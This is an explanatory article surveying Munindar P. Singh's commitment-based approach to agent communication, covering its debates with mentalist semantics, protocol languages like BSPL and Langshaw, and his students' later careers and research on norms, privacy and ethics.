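# Munindar P. Singh's influence: his students, the commitment-based approach to agents, and his awards

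## What is the commitment-based approach, and what did Singh contribute to it?

Munindar P. Singh is a computer scientist who works on multiagent systems, in which several programs, called agents, each act and decide on behalf of a person or an organisation. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 1993, joined North Carolina State University in 1995 and has been its SAS Institute Distinguished Professor of Computer Science since April 2023. He is known for the commitment-based approach to communication between agents, which defines the meaning of a message by the promises it publicly creates or changes, not by what the sender privately believes or intends.

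The approach addresses a problem that arises when different parties own the agents. A bank that runs databases in several cities can control them all, but when it settles a trade with another bank, neither side can force the other to do anything, and their goals may conflict. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, use this example to explain what they call open systems. The designer of an open system specifies roles and messages without knowing whose agents will fill the roles, and no participant can look inside another's agent. If a trade goes wrong, the messages are most of what the two sides have in common, so their meaning matters a lot.

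### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

In the 1990s, two languages for such messages dominated discussion. The older was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, whose designers thought of each agent as a store of knowledge. One agent could tell another a fact, ask it a question or give it a goal to achieve. The newer was FIPA ACL, the agent communication language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an industry standards body.

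FIPA gave its messages exact definitions. In the version that FIPA (2002) issued as a standard, agent i may send agent j the message "inform φ" only under this condition:

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The first part means that i believes φ. The second means that i does not believe that j already has a view on φ, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect is Bⱼφ, meaning that j comes to believe φ too. These definitions are binding, so any agent that implements "inform" must implement it in this sense.

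Most of the other messages, including offers, build on this one. FIPA's example of "propose" is an agent that offers to sell 50 boxes of plums for $5. Formally, the seller informs the buyer that the seller will intend to sell once the buyer wants the sale and the conditions hold. An offer is therefore a report about the seller's future state of mind. Researchers call this way of defining messages mentalist semantics.

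### The 1998 argument

Singh argued against it in his 1998 paper *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*. He criticized KQML and Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA was then basing its standard. The paper later received the Influential Paper Award from IFAAMAS (2016), the foundation that runs the field's main conference.

Singh started from the purpose of a standard, which is to let agents understand one another even when the companies that built them have never dealt with each other. For a standard to be useful, somebody must be able to work out whose agent departed from it when an exchange breaks down.

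Suppose that an agent, Avi, informs another agent, Bob, that it is raining. On a mentalist definition, Avi complied only if Avi believed it. An outsider could look for an explicit list of beliefs in Avi's code and check whether rain is on it. But most working programs keep no such list, and two agents with identical lists may behave quite differently because the rest of their code differs. The outsider could instead attribute beliefs to Avi without requiring a list, but then anyone could claim that Avi believes anything. Either way, the outsider has to take the designer's word for it. Singh thought this no better than certifying a program as correct because the programmer had typed in a comment saying it was.

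But outsiders can observe what agents say and do. A bidder at an auction owes the price even if they never meant to pay, because the auction's conventions make a bid binding. Singh proposed defining agents' messages the same way. Each role in a group of agents would have commitments to the other roles, and a protocol would be a set of commitments instead of a fixed sequence of steps. For example, a seller might have to answer every request for a price, quote everyone the same price during a given period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. A tester could check these rules using only the messages, so the seller could keep its source code secret. Definitions based on a message's public effects are called social semantics.

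The paper also criticizes Arcol for limiting agents' autonomy by requiring them to be sincere and cooperative. This is reasonable for a program that serves its own user, but not for traders in a market. Arcol even rules out some harmless remarks. For example, Avi could not end a negotiation by restating the agreed price, because Avi knows that Bob already believes it.

The argument about compliance looks sound for open systems but is much weaker elsewhere, because a company that writes all of its own agents can stipulate what counts as a belief and then inspect the code. The argument also establishes less than Singh wanted. It shows that the meaning of a message must be public if strangers are to check compliance, but it doesn't show that commitments are the right public basis for that meaning. Some researchers who agree that meaning must be public have doubted that it should be based on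 commitments.

### What a commitment is

Today a commitment is usually written C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) gives "if you pay, I will deliver the goods" as a typical case. The antecedent of an unconditional commitment is "true".

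Singh arrived at this form by stages. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) he wrote C(x, y, G, p), with a debtor x, a creditor y and a single condition p. The remaining term, G, stands for the group in which the commitment arises, for instance a marketplace, whose norms apply and which can settle disputes. This version had no separate antecedent. It did have six operations, which researchers still use:

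- **Create** brings the commitment into existence, typically because an agent takes on a role or acts on a policy.
- **Discharge** satisfies it. This happens together with whatever action makes the condition true.
- **Cancel** is the debtor's withdrawal, subject to the rules of the group.
- **Release** lets the debtor off without counting as success or failure. The creditor or the group may do it.
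- **Delegate** puts another member of the group in the debtor's place. The new debtor or the group may do it.
- **Assign** puts another member in the creditor's place. The present creditor, if authorised, or the group may do it.

An agent can perform most of these operations just by saying so. Discharge is the exception, because a debtor cannot normally deliver goods by announcing that it has delivered them.

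In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later essay on the history of the idea, Singh sets out two more terms for the conditional form. A commitment becomes detached when its antecedent comes true, and the debtor violates it by then failing to discharge it. In the essay, unlike in the 1999 paper, the old debtor is the one who delegates. This is closer to ordinary speech, but it leaves open whether the new debtor has to agree.

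### A book for $10

Suppose that a seller offers a buyer a book for $10. The offer creates the commitment C(seller, buyer, buyer pays $10, seller delivers book).

| Event | State of the commitment afterwards |
|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer | Created: active, but conditional on payment |
| The buyer pays $10 | Detached: the seller now owes the book unconditionally |
| *Either* the seller delivers the book | Discharged: no longer active |
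| *Or* the seller fails to deliver it | Violated |

The third and fourth rows are alternatives. Failure can only be judged against an end point, because a book that has not arrived on Tuesday may still arrive on Wednesday. By Singh's test, an agent complies if the exchange does not end with it as the debtor of a detached commitment that it has not discharged. A practical offer would therefore include a delivery date in the consequent.

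The seller can also send the book before the buyer pays, which discharges the commitment without its ever becoming detached. The buyer then owes nothing under this commitment, because only the seller promised anything. A careful seller would want a second commitment in the other direction, C(buyer, seller, seller delivers book, buyer pays $10). Singh notes that such pairs are common in business protocols.

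The other operations also apply to this sale. The seller might cancel the offer before payment, or the buyer might pay and then release the seller. The seller could delegate the delivery to a warehouse. The buyer could assign the commitment to a friend, and the seller would then owe the book to the friend.

Under FIPA's definition of "propose", by contrast, failure to deliver the book would not show that the seller's offer broke the standard, because the seller may have sincerely expected to form the intention to sell. Under the commitment-based approach, failure to deliver violates the seller's commitment, whatever the seller expected or intended.

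The commitment-based approach assumes that both sides agree on what happened, but giving messages a public meaning doesn't guarantee that they will. In his part of the 2011 paper, Amit Chopra points out that messages can cross on a network, leading a customer to conclude that a merchant owes it goods while the merchant concludes the opposite. If the merchant withdraws its offer while the customer's payment is on its way, the two may honestly disagree about the commitment.

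### Castelfranchi and the other sources

The idea of owing something to a specific party is much older than computing. Singh's 1999 paper draws on Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century jurist who analysed rights and duties as relations between two parties, and on speech act theory, the philosophical study of how people do things by speaking, such as promising or appointing.

Within AI, the most important other source is Cristiano Castelfranchi, who brought ideas from social psychology to the study of agents. In 1995 he described social commitment as one agent's commitment to another, and distinguished it from an individual commitment that several agents happen to share. He stressed the entitlements it gives the creditor and used it to explain how groups and organisations function. Singh had already distinguished "social" from "psychological" commitments in a short 1991 paper. He says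 that other AI researchers resisted the notion and that Castelfranchi's support helped it when it was new. Singh can therefore claim to have stated the idea early, but hardly to have developed it alone.

Castelfranchi and Singh disagreed about how much a commitment depends on the parties' mental states. Castelfranchi held that the creditor must want the promised result, both parties must know this, and the creditor must accept the commitment. Singh replied that a professor who posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship is bound from the moment of posting, before the student has read or accepted the offer. Castelfranchi worried that without acceptance an agent could "commit" to harming somebody, which is a threat. Singh answered that the victim can ignore such a commitment or release the debtor from it, and that a malicious agent could do harm anyway. Singh's definition is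 plainly more convenient for offers, because it makes clear that the offerer is already bound while waiting for a reply. His answer about threats is less satisfying. It shows that the definition does no damage, but the definition still classes threats with promises.

Singh's work was new mainly in how it used the concept. He removed the psychological conditions, gave cancellation and transfer as much attention as fulfilment, and treated commitments as the meaning of messages. A programmer can then use a formula to understand what an offer means, and an outsider can use the same formula to check whether the seller kept to it. He and his students later turned such formulas into working protocols.

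### The case for mental states

It is hard to find a point-by-point reply by FIPA's designers to the 1998 paper, but their reasons for the design are on record. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, the submission that proposed Arcol as a standard, bases its case on agents' ability to reason. It argues that an agent with a built-in theory of communication and cooperation can work out what to say without a rigid script, and that developers can add a new service without specifying how it relates to every existing one.

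That is a real advantage, and Singh never told designers to stop using beliefs and intentions inside their own agents. But it does not answer his objection, because it concerns how an agent chooses its messages rather than how an outsider checks them. Experience with software also supports his objection. JADE, a widely known toolkit for building agents, supplies FIPA's message types but does not implement their semantics, which Chopra and colleagues attribute to the practical difficulty of doing so. Developers later wrote an extension to implement them. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* describes a framework with a store of beliefs and a planner, which suggests that mentalist definitions can be programmed. Its example of a basic check is that an "inform" message may not contain an action where a proposition belongs. That check catches malformed messages but cannot detect whether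 another company's agent is lying.

Castelfranchi defended the role of mental states more broadly in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, where he held that important levels of coordination and cooperation require agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. This may well be true, but it doesn't make beliefs part of what a commitment is. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every passenger but cannot have the goal of boarding them all. When 101 people turn up, the airline's commitments determine what it owes them.

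Frank Dignum, another contributor to the 2011 paper, objected that commitments only move the problem, since nothing in the definition connects an agent's commitments to its behaviour. Chopra answered that commitments are meant to give others a standard for judging behaviour, not to predict it. He seems right, but Dignum's objection still matters in practice, because a buyer who can prove a violation still has no book unless a marketplace, a court or the threat of a lost reputation backs the commitment.

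By 2011 these researchers had largely settled the argument over mental states. All nine authors agreed that communication in open systems needs a social semantics and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for such systems. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be, because the group included Singh and two of his former doctoral students, Chopra and Pınar Yolum.

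Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis argued that convention, rather than commitment, is the foundation of communication, and that an assertion is not a kind of promise. When someone says that the meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, nobody has taken on an obligation. Singh replied by distinguishing practical commitments, to do something, from dialectical commitments, to stand by a claim. In his view, an assertion creates a dialectical commitment, and a convention is itself something that the members of a community commit to. The distinction handles assertions reasonably well, but it is more doubtful that it explains conventions, because a community needs some convention in place before anyone's message can count as a commitment.

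## What did his students add to commitments and protocols?

Singh's work of the 1990s gave messages a public meaning, but programmers still needed to know how an agent should choose its next message, what to do when messages arrive late, and how to work out who owes what across thousands of orders. Singh took up these problems with his doctoral students, above all Pınar Yolum, Amit Chopra, Pankaj Telang and Samuel Christie. He co-wrote all of the group's papers described below, so it is often hard to tell who had which idea.

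### Commitment machines

Yolum started from the problem that ordinary protocols are rigid. Her example was NetBill, a protocol for selling software and documents online. Her simplified version has six messages in a fixed order. The customer asks for a quote, the merchant sends one, and the customer accepts. The merchant then sends the encrypted goods, the customer pays, and the merchant sends a receipt containing the key to decrypt them.

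Engineers usually write such a protocol as a finite state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows for the permitted messages. An agent that departs from the diagram breaks the protocol even if nobody is worse off. For instance, the merchant cannot advertise by sending an unrequested quote, or let a customer try the goods before agreeing to buy.

In *Commitment Machines*, a paper presented in 2001, Yolum and Singh replaced the fixed transitions between a protocol's states with meanings for its messages. In a commitment machine, a state is a set of facts and commitments, and each message has a defined effect on them. An agent finds the next state by adding the message's effect to the current state and updating the commitments. The designer lists acceptable final states, and the agents may use any sequence of messages that reaches one.

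A year later, Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, rewrote the approach in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from the events so far. They used it to trace a sale that starts with the goods:

| Message | Facts afterwards | Merchant's commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant sends the goods | Goods delivered | To send a receipt if the customer pays |
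| Customer pays | Goods delivered, payment made | To send a receipt |
| Merchant sends the receipt | Goods delivered, payment made, receipt delivered | None |

The sale takes three messages instead of six, and both sides get what they wanted. The customer never promised to pay and so violates nothing by ignoring the goods, but the encryption protects the merchant.

Yolum and Singh also gave their rules to a planner, a program that searches for actions leading to a chosen state. They chose a state in which the merchant had sent the goods and the customer owed payment. The planner found a three-step sequence (quote, acceptance, goods) and a two-step sequence that skipped the quote.

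This kind of reasoning can be slow, and simple agents cannot do it at all. The 2001 paper therefore includes a procedure for compiling a commitment machine into a finite state machine. Yolum and Singh proved that the finite state machine never permits a sequence that the commitment machine forbids. They also proved that it can reproduce the effect of every permitted sequence from the usual starting state if the designer's set of states meets certain conditions.

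In *Formalizing Communication Protocols for Multiagent Systems*, Singh later judged the existing versions of commitment machines not general or rigorous enough, and extended them to protocols that never end. But a commitment machine has a single current state, whereas on a real network each agent knows only the messages it has sent or received.

### When debtor and creditor disagree

Chopra addressed this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Commitment Alignment*, which he defended in 2008 according to the website of North Carolina State University's *Multiagent Systems and Social AI Laboratory*. Two agents are aligned if, whenever the creditor can infer from its own messages that a commitment is in force, the debtor can infer the same from its messages. The requirement runs only in this direction because a creditor that expects something the debtor doesn't know it owes can cause harm. A merchant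 that has sent an offer knows that it is committed before the customer does, which is harmless.

Some misalignments resolve on their own. If a customer pays a merchant directly, then once the payment arrives, the merchant knows that it must deliver. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017), which Chopra and Singh co-wrote, describes a case where waiting does not help. A merchant promises to ship goods within five time units of payment, but the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for both sides. The customer now concludes that the merchant owes the goods. The merchant has received no message about the payment, so it could miss the deadline without knowing that there was one.

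The customer can fix this by forwarding the payment message to the merchant. Tosca is a method that finds such gaps automatically. Given a protocol and a set of commitments, it adds the necessary forwarding messages to the protocol. Chopra and Singh had earlier put the fix into algorithms that each agent had to run. Putting it into the protocol gives companies more freedom in how they build their agents. Forwarding still takes time, however, and if the message takes more than five time units to arrive, the merchant learns of its commitment only after violating it.

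Alignment presupposes that each agent can work out the state of a commitment from its messages. Cupid, a language that Chopra and Singh published in 2015, does this with a database. The designer states which messages create, detach and discharge a commitment, with any deadlines, and a compiler turns the definition into database queries. In an example from King and colleagues, a quote creates the merchant's commitment, payment within ten time units of the quote detaches it, and shipment within five time units of payment discharges it. Four invented orders show what a query at time 20 would return:

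| Order | Quote | Payment | Shipment | State at time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 7 | Discharged |
| B | 0 | 4 | None | Violated (since time 9) |
| C | 0 | None | None | Expired: the merchant owes nothing |
| D | 15 | None | None | Created: the customer can still pay |

The order number ties each payment and shipment to the right quote, so one definition covers any number of sales. Commitments can also depend on one another. In the escrow case, the escrow service commits to paying the merchant once the merchant has fulfilled its commitment to the customer.

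### Business models and goals

An agent that knows what it owes still has to decide what to do, which was one of Frank Dignum's criticisms of commitments. Telang, whose 2013 thesis was *Multiagent Business Modeling*, worked on how an agent's commitments relate to that decision. His business models describe a venture by what the participants owe one another instead of by a sequence of tasks. A model of car insurance, for example, might state that the insurer will pay a garage for approved repairs, without specifying how the garage organises the work.

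Telang also linked commitments, which are public, to goals, which are private. For example, a garage that wants money can offer a repair in return for payment. Once the customer pays, the garage has a reason to adopt the repair as a goal. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* extends this work with templates that an agent can reuse for different customers and goods. Earlier methods let a planner choose an agent's actions from its goals and commitments, but they treated every case as a separate proposition.

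In 2023 Telang, Singh and Neil Yorke-Smith added maintenance commitments, in which the debtor promises to keep a condition true, as when a company promises to keep a website online. The usual life cycle doesn't suit such promises well, because no single event fulfils them.

All this helps a company design an agent that keeps its commitments. It answers only half of Dignum's complaint, because a company cannot make anyone else's agent adopt the right goals.

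### Protocols without a fixed order

Commitments define what messages mean, but they don't determine which messages an agent can send. For example, a seller cannot quote a price for an item that nobody has named. Singh introduced BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, in 2011 to specify such constraints without fixing the order of messages. Chopra and Christie then developed these information protocols with him.

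Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, explain the idea with a small protocol called Flexible Purchase. It has three messages:

| Message | Sender | "In" parameters | "Out" parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | None | ID, item |
| Shipment | Seller | ID, item | status |
| Payment | Buyer | ID, item | paid |

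An agent may send a message only if it already knows every "in" parameter from messages it has sent or received. An "out" parameter must still be unknown to the sender, which gives it a value by sending the message. The ID is the key that identifies a purchase, and each parameter can have only one value within a purchase.

Once the buyer has sent a Request, it knows the ID and the item and can pay at any time. The seller can ship as soon as it knows them too, so Payment and Shipment may be in transit at the same time. If the Payment arrives before the Request, the seller can still ship, because the Payment also contains the ID and the item. Sending a message twice does no harm, since the copy adds no information.

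A designer can check such a protocol with Tango, which Singh and Christie introduced in 2021. A protocol is *safe* if no exchange can give one parameter two values, and *live* if every exchange can run to completion. Checking is difficult because events can occur in many orders. Flexible Purchase has six events, because agents send and receive three messages. The buyer must send the Request first. The other five events can be arranged in 120 orders, but only 30 of them have Payment and Shipment sent before they are received. Of those 30, 18 are impossible because the seller would ship before receiving either message from the buyer, and so without knowing the item. That leaves 12 complete orders, or "maximal paths".

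Tango reduces the 12 orders to one. In this protocol, no action by one agent prevents an action by the other, so the order of events does not affect whether the exchange can finish or produce a conflict. This saves a few thousandths of a second here, but the number of orders can grow exponentially with the size of a protocol.

Chopra and colleagues also used Tango to test a faulty version in which Shipment creates "paid" instead of "status". They found that the protocol was unsafe, because the buyer and the seller could both set "paid" at the same time, and that no exchange could finish, because no message gave "status" a value.

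### Rival notations

The group claims that older protocol languages cannot express even Flexible Purchase. Its main evidence is *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019; published in a journal in 2020), which compares BSPL with four other languages, including Scribble. To write Flexible Purchase in Scribble, a designer has to offer two sequences, payment first or shipment first, and name the party who chooses between them. In Flexible Purchase, nobody makes that choice, because each side acts without knowing what the other has done. Scribble rejects the protocol as impossible to carry out.

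BSPL fully met all seven of the comparison's criteria, and no other language fully met more than one. However, BSPL's inventor and his collaborators made the comparison themselves. They chose criteria about decentralised systems, for which they had designed BSPL, and set aside ease of use, popularity and tool support. The individual findings deserve more trust than the overall score because they rest on short protocols that anyone can check, and because people who had worked on two of the rival languages advised the authors.

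Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham (2018) compared protocol notations by other criteria and reached a different result. Their paper, *A new Hierarchical Agent Protocol Notation*, presented HAPN, a graphical notation that extends finite state machines with variables and nested protocols and is meant for practising designers. They scored notations partly by how many of four interaction patterns each could handle. HAPN handled all four, with some qualification, while BSPL handled three and commitment machines two. They accepted that BSPL and commitment machines were simple and expressive but doubted that either was usable. After trying to write protocols in BSPL, they called it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation". Michael Winikoff knew commitment machines well, having published an improved version of them in 2004.

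Their evidence on usability is weaker than that verdict suggests. They tested HAPN on human subjects against two other graphical notations, but did not test BSPL, and found no significant difference in how well people understood the protocols. HAPN also lets designers treat a message as arriving the moment it is sent, so they can draw protocols that cannot work. In one of their examples, a bidder may send a bid just as the auctioneer closes the auction. Designers have to look for such races and fix them.

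Each team's approach did better on the criteria that team chose. The two results are compatible because BSPL handles unreliable networks better, while HAPN may well be easier to draw and read. Neither team measured whether programmers build better systems with one than with the other.

### From protocols to working agents

The group has responded to the complaint about usability by building tools on top of BSPL. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) describes a way of programming agents in which a component called an adapter handles the protocol. The adapter stores the agent's messages, works out which messages the agent may send next and presents each one as a partly completed form. The programmer writes only the code that chooses forms and fills in the blanks.

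For example, a buyer that has received a quote gets one form for buying and another for rejecting. Its programmer might write code that buys if the price is below 20 and rejects otherwise. Both messages set the same "out" parameter, so the buyer can send only one. If faulty code completes both forms, the adapter sends neither.

Kiko agents can use a basic internet service that may lose or reorder messages. Mandrake, published a year earlier, deals with expected messages that don't arrive. A seller that has shipped goods but received no payment cannot tell whether the payment got lost or the buyer never sent it. Standard networking software can resend a lost message, but it cannot help if the buyer sent nothing. With Mandrake, the seller's programmer can write a policy such as reminding the buyer daily, up to five times, until the payment arrives.

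Neither tool uses commitments. An agent built with Kiko can determine that it is allowed to pay, but not whether it owes payment. In 2025, Chopra, Matteo Baldoni, Christie and Singh published Azorus, which combines commitments with protocols. It builds on Orpheus, which applies Kiko's method to Jason, a language for programming agents that have beliefs and goals. Azorus adds a version of Cupid, so an agent can query the state of its commitments and then choose among the messages that the protocol allows.

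Azorus came 14 years after BSPL, and the toolsuite paper lists it as alpha software, the least mature of the group's six active tools. The approach's central promise, agents that reason about commitments over a real network, was therefore still at an early stage in 2025.

The toolsuite paper also acknowledges that BSPL is low-level, comparing it to an assembly language. To stop a buyer from both accepting and rejecting an offer, a designer has to add an extra parameter unrelated to the meaning of either message. Singh, Christie and Chopra published a higher-level language, Langshaw, in 2024. In Langshaw, a designer writes "nono" to stop two actions from both occurring and "nogo" to let one action block another. "Sayso" specifies who has priority over each decision. In a purchase, the buyer might have priority over the item and the seller over the price, so if both name an item at the same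 time, the buyer's choice stands. A compiler then produces the BSPL protocol, including the extra parameters.

### Strabo

The group's most recent test of these ideas is *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026), which studies the Universal Commerce Protocol, a Google-led standard for AI agents that shop for users. The protocol's designers specified it with data formats, prose and examples. Christie and his co-authors rewrote the checkout part in Langshaw and used the result to build a shopping agent. They connected the agent to Google's sample shop through a proxy that translates between the two systems, and the agent completed purchases.

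Writing the rules formally showed that the standard relies on an unstated assumption that a shopping agent waits for each reply before sending its next instruction. If an agent changes an order and immediately completes the purchase, the second message may arrive first, and the shop may process the old order. The agent took 97 lines of code and the proxy another 163, so the fairer comparison is 260 lines against 915 for Google's sample client.

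Strabo adds evidence that agents built with the group's methods can work with software from people who have never adopted them, so a company could try the methods without waiting for its trading partners. However, the test covered only checkout and two of the standard's roles, and the paper does not present it as a full check of conformity. The basic version has no direct way to amend an order. The agent cancels the checkout and starts another, so an observer cannot tell a revision from a real cancellation.

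The Langshaw model of checkout contains no commitments either. It specifies who may do what and when, but not what the shop owes a customer who has paid. The agent and the proxy shared a central server, so the test did not cover the decentralised operation for which the group designed its protocols. It also did not address heavy traffic. Chopra and colleagues had already acknowledged in the toolsuite paper that research on engineering multiagent systems, including their own, does not explain how to build such systems at large scale.

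## Where did his students and postdocs go, and what do they work on?

Singh has supervised many more people than the few who worked on commitment machines and BSPL. North Carolina State University lists 37 doctoral graduates of his laboratory, from Jie Xing in May 2001 to Seoyeong Park in November 2025. Six of them mentioned commitments in their dissertation titles: Xing, Feng Wan, Ashok Mallya, Zhengang Cheng, Amit Chopra and Scott Gerard. Gerard defended his dissertation in April 2013, and none of the 18 later graduates used the word in a title.

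Dissertation titles undercount the students who worked on commitments. Pankaj Telang's title does not mention them, but his business models consist largely of commitments. Nirmit Desai wrote his 2007 dissertation on contracts and processes between organisations, and in the same year published a paper with Chopra and Singh on commitments in business processes. Samuel Christie's dissertation, defended in 2022, is part of the work on information protocols. Pınar Yolum wrote her master's thesis on commitments in 2000, but her doctorate was on referral networks, in which agents find trustworthy providers by asking one another.

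Most of Singh's doctoral students worked on topics other than commitments, even on a generous count of those who did. Of the first 19 dissertations, five have "trust" in the title, nearly as many as mention commitments there. More than half of the later 18 are about language, news or social media.

### Mostly into companies

Singh's CV from about mid-2024 lists an employer or a start-up for 33 of the 34 students who had graduated by then. Twenty-seven worked at companies and six at universities. IBM employed four, Amazon three, and SAS Institute, Cisco, Apple and Meta two each. Some of these are first jobs and others are later ones, and a few entries are out of date. Christie, for example, is listed as working on a start-up but is now a postdoc in Singh's laboratory.

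Of the six graduates whose thesis titles mention commitments, five went to companies and only Chopra became an academic. The five may well have used what they learned, but their employers' names alone are not evidence of that. Gerard and Telang continued the research after taking jobs in industry. In 2015 they and two coauthors, Singh and his student Anup Kalia, published a method for combining commitment protocols.

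Singh has had 11 postdocs, counting Christie, and six of them had already earned their doctorates with him. Özgür Kafalı is the best documented of the other five. He worked with Singh and Laurie Williams from 2015 to 2017, applying norms to security and privacy, and then moved to the University of Kent. One of his studies with them compared a security policy, the American medical privacy law HIPAA, with real breaches. Saikath Bhattacharya went to the Milwaukee School of Engineering, and Rahul Pandita and Hongying Du went to Microsoft.

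In 2021 the university's Graduate School gave Singh its Outstanding Graduate Faculty Mentor Award. The award is a good sign about his supervision, but it doesn't show whether his students took up his ideas.

### Chopra, Telang and Yolum

Chopra has stayed closest to the original subject. After four years as a postdoc in Trento, he joined Lancaster University in 2012 and has been a senior lecturer there since 2016. He calls his research programme interaction-oriented programming, in which a designer starts from the protocols and norms between agents rather than from the agents themselves. From 2016 to 2023 he led a £1.55 million project on protocols for distributed multiagent systems, with money from EPSRC, the British funder of engineering research.

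It is hard to say how independent of Singh this work is. Singh co-authored 12 of the 14 journal articles and 29 of the 35 full conference papers on Chopra's CV, which runs to 2024. The clearest exceptions date from Trento, where Chopra worked with Fabiano Dalpiaz, Paolo Giorgini and John Mylopoulos on reasoning about an agent's goals together with its commitments. Chopra therefore took commitments to a group outside North Carolina, but he did most of his later work on them with Singh, his former supervisor.

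Amit K. Chopra's recent work reconnects protocols with agents' mental states. His bibliography lists *Argus*, a 2025 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on programming with protocols in a belief-desire-intention architecture, which builds an agent around explicit beliefs and goals.

Telang works at SAS Institute in Cary, near Raleigh, and has published on commitments for a decade after his doctorate. In 2015 he, Kalia, John Madden and Singh combined Singh's two kinds of commitment, practical and dialectical, in a model of business services. Their paper won a best paper award at a conference on service-oriented computing. His 2023 article on maintenance commitments is his latest paper in Singh's CV. Like Chopra, he has done much of this work with Singh.

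Yolum taught at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul before moving to the Netherlands, where she has been full professor of trustworthy artificial intelligence since May 2023, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. P. Yolum Birbil*. Her main independent subject is privacy. In Istanbul she worked on a project to detect and prevent privacy violations in online social networks, and the project produced open-source software, according to Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. Pinar Yolum Birbil*. Yolum's (2025) abstract for a conference talk in Raleigh describes software assistants that reason about norms, contexts and values to help people decide what data to share.

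Norms therefore remain in her work, but she uses them differently. They define what a message means in a commitment machine, while in a privacy assistant they are part of the information about people that the software needs to give good advice.

### From commitments to values

Pradeep Murukannaiah and Nirav Ajmeri made a similar move with Singh. Murukannaiah finished his doctorate in 2016 and taught at the Rochester Institute of Technology before moving to Delft University of Technology, where he describes himself as an associate professor. He works on software that helps people deliberate about public questions such as climate policy, partly by identifying participants' values from their writing. Ajmeri finished in 2018, stayed on as a postdoc with Singh and Williams in 2019 and 2020, and is now a senior lecturer at the University of Bristol. On his website, he says he aims to build agents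 that consider social norms and human values when they support a user's decisions.

Murukannaiah and Ajmeri explain the reasons for the move most clearly in a short paper with Singh and Catholijn Jonker of Delft, *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020). They complained that research on AI ethics mostly considers one machine at a time, such as a car that must choose whom to hit or an algorithm that makes biased decisions. They proposed studying whole sociotechnical systems, made up of people, organisations and the agents that act for them. Norms state what the people and organisations may legitimately expect of one another. A commitment is one kind of norm, so the older work fits within this approach.

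But norms alone cannot settle an ethical question, because an agent may faithfully carry out an unethical instruction, and a check of its messages would find nothing wrong. Murukannaiah and colleagues therefore added values, such as safety and privacy, and let a person's ranking of them change with the situation. In their example, Charlie is visually impaired. When he travels alone, his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends, because he then puts safety before privacy. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent does not need to share them.

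People's values conflict, so a system also needs a rule for weighing them, called an ethical posture. An egalitarian posture minimises the differences in how well people's preferences are met. A utilitarian one maximises the total benefit and ignores those differences. An agent's user may hold a different posture from the one the designers built into the system.

The paper also uses norms to explain privacy and accountability. Under the theory of privacy it cites, a violation occurs when information flows in a way that breaks the norms of its context. An autonomous party can always break a norm, but the norm gives others a basis for holding it to account. This is a fairly direct extension of Singh's earlier work on compliance.

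The part about values is harder to reconcile with Singh's 1998 argument. He had objected that nobody can check what another party's agent believes, and people's values are no easier to observe. The paper says that asking people directly would probably fail, because answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict behaviour. It suggests that an agent infer values from what its user does and approves of, and from how other people react. This is reasonable if the inference only guides the agent's own choices, since the norms can remain the public standard. But whether the whole system is ethical then depends on guesses about people's preferences.

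Their discussion of consent returns to the old dispute over mental states. They describe one view that consent is an inner choice and another that it is an act of communication that gives the other party a power. They leave the question open, although Singh's work on commitments seems to favour the second view.

*New Foundations* shared first place in the 2020 Blue Sky awards with a paper by Virginia and Frank Dignum, according to *Blue Sky Conference Track at AAMAS 2020* (2020), the announcement by the prize's sponsor, the Computing Community Consortium. The awards recognize visions meant to stimulate new research, rather than results. *New Foundations* is five pages long, poses six research questions and includes no tests.

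The turn to privacy and ethics also predates the 2020 paper. Murukannaiah and Ajmeri both had privacy in their dissertation titles, and the paper takes its model of a sociotechnical system from earlier work by Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh. Funding may also have mattered. Singh has co-directed his university's Science of Security Lablet since 2014, and the Lablet supported Ajmeri's postdoc and part of the work on the 2020 paper.

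Yolum is more sceptical than Murukannaiah and colleagues about how much one research programme can promise. They wrote that their new foundations can and should also address fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Utrecht University's *“I don’t know,” says the trustworthy algorithm* reports that Yolum, in her inaugural lecture of July 2024, called it unrealistic to demand that AI systems be accountable, transparent, fair, explainable and ethical. She argued for systems that give people reasons to trust their results, for example by sometimes saying that they don't know.

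### An experiment on fair norms

Ajmeri's group in Bristol has since tested one way of building an ethical posture into agents. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024) addresses the worry that agents which learn norms by copying others will also copy unfair ones. It uses maximin, a principle from the philosopher John Rawls that favours the option which leaves the worst-off as well off as possible.

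In their simulation, four agents forage on a grid that starts with 12 berries. At each step an agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Each agent begins with 5.0 units of health, loses 0.01 at every step and gains 0.1 from each berry it eats. Its well-being is in effect the number of steps it could survive on its health and the berries in its bag.

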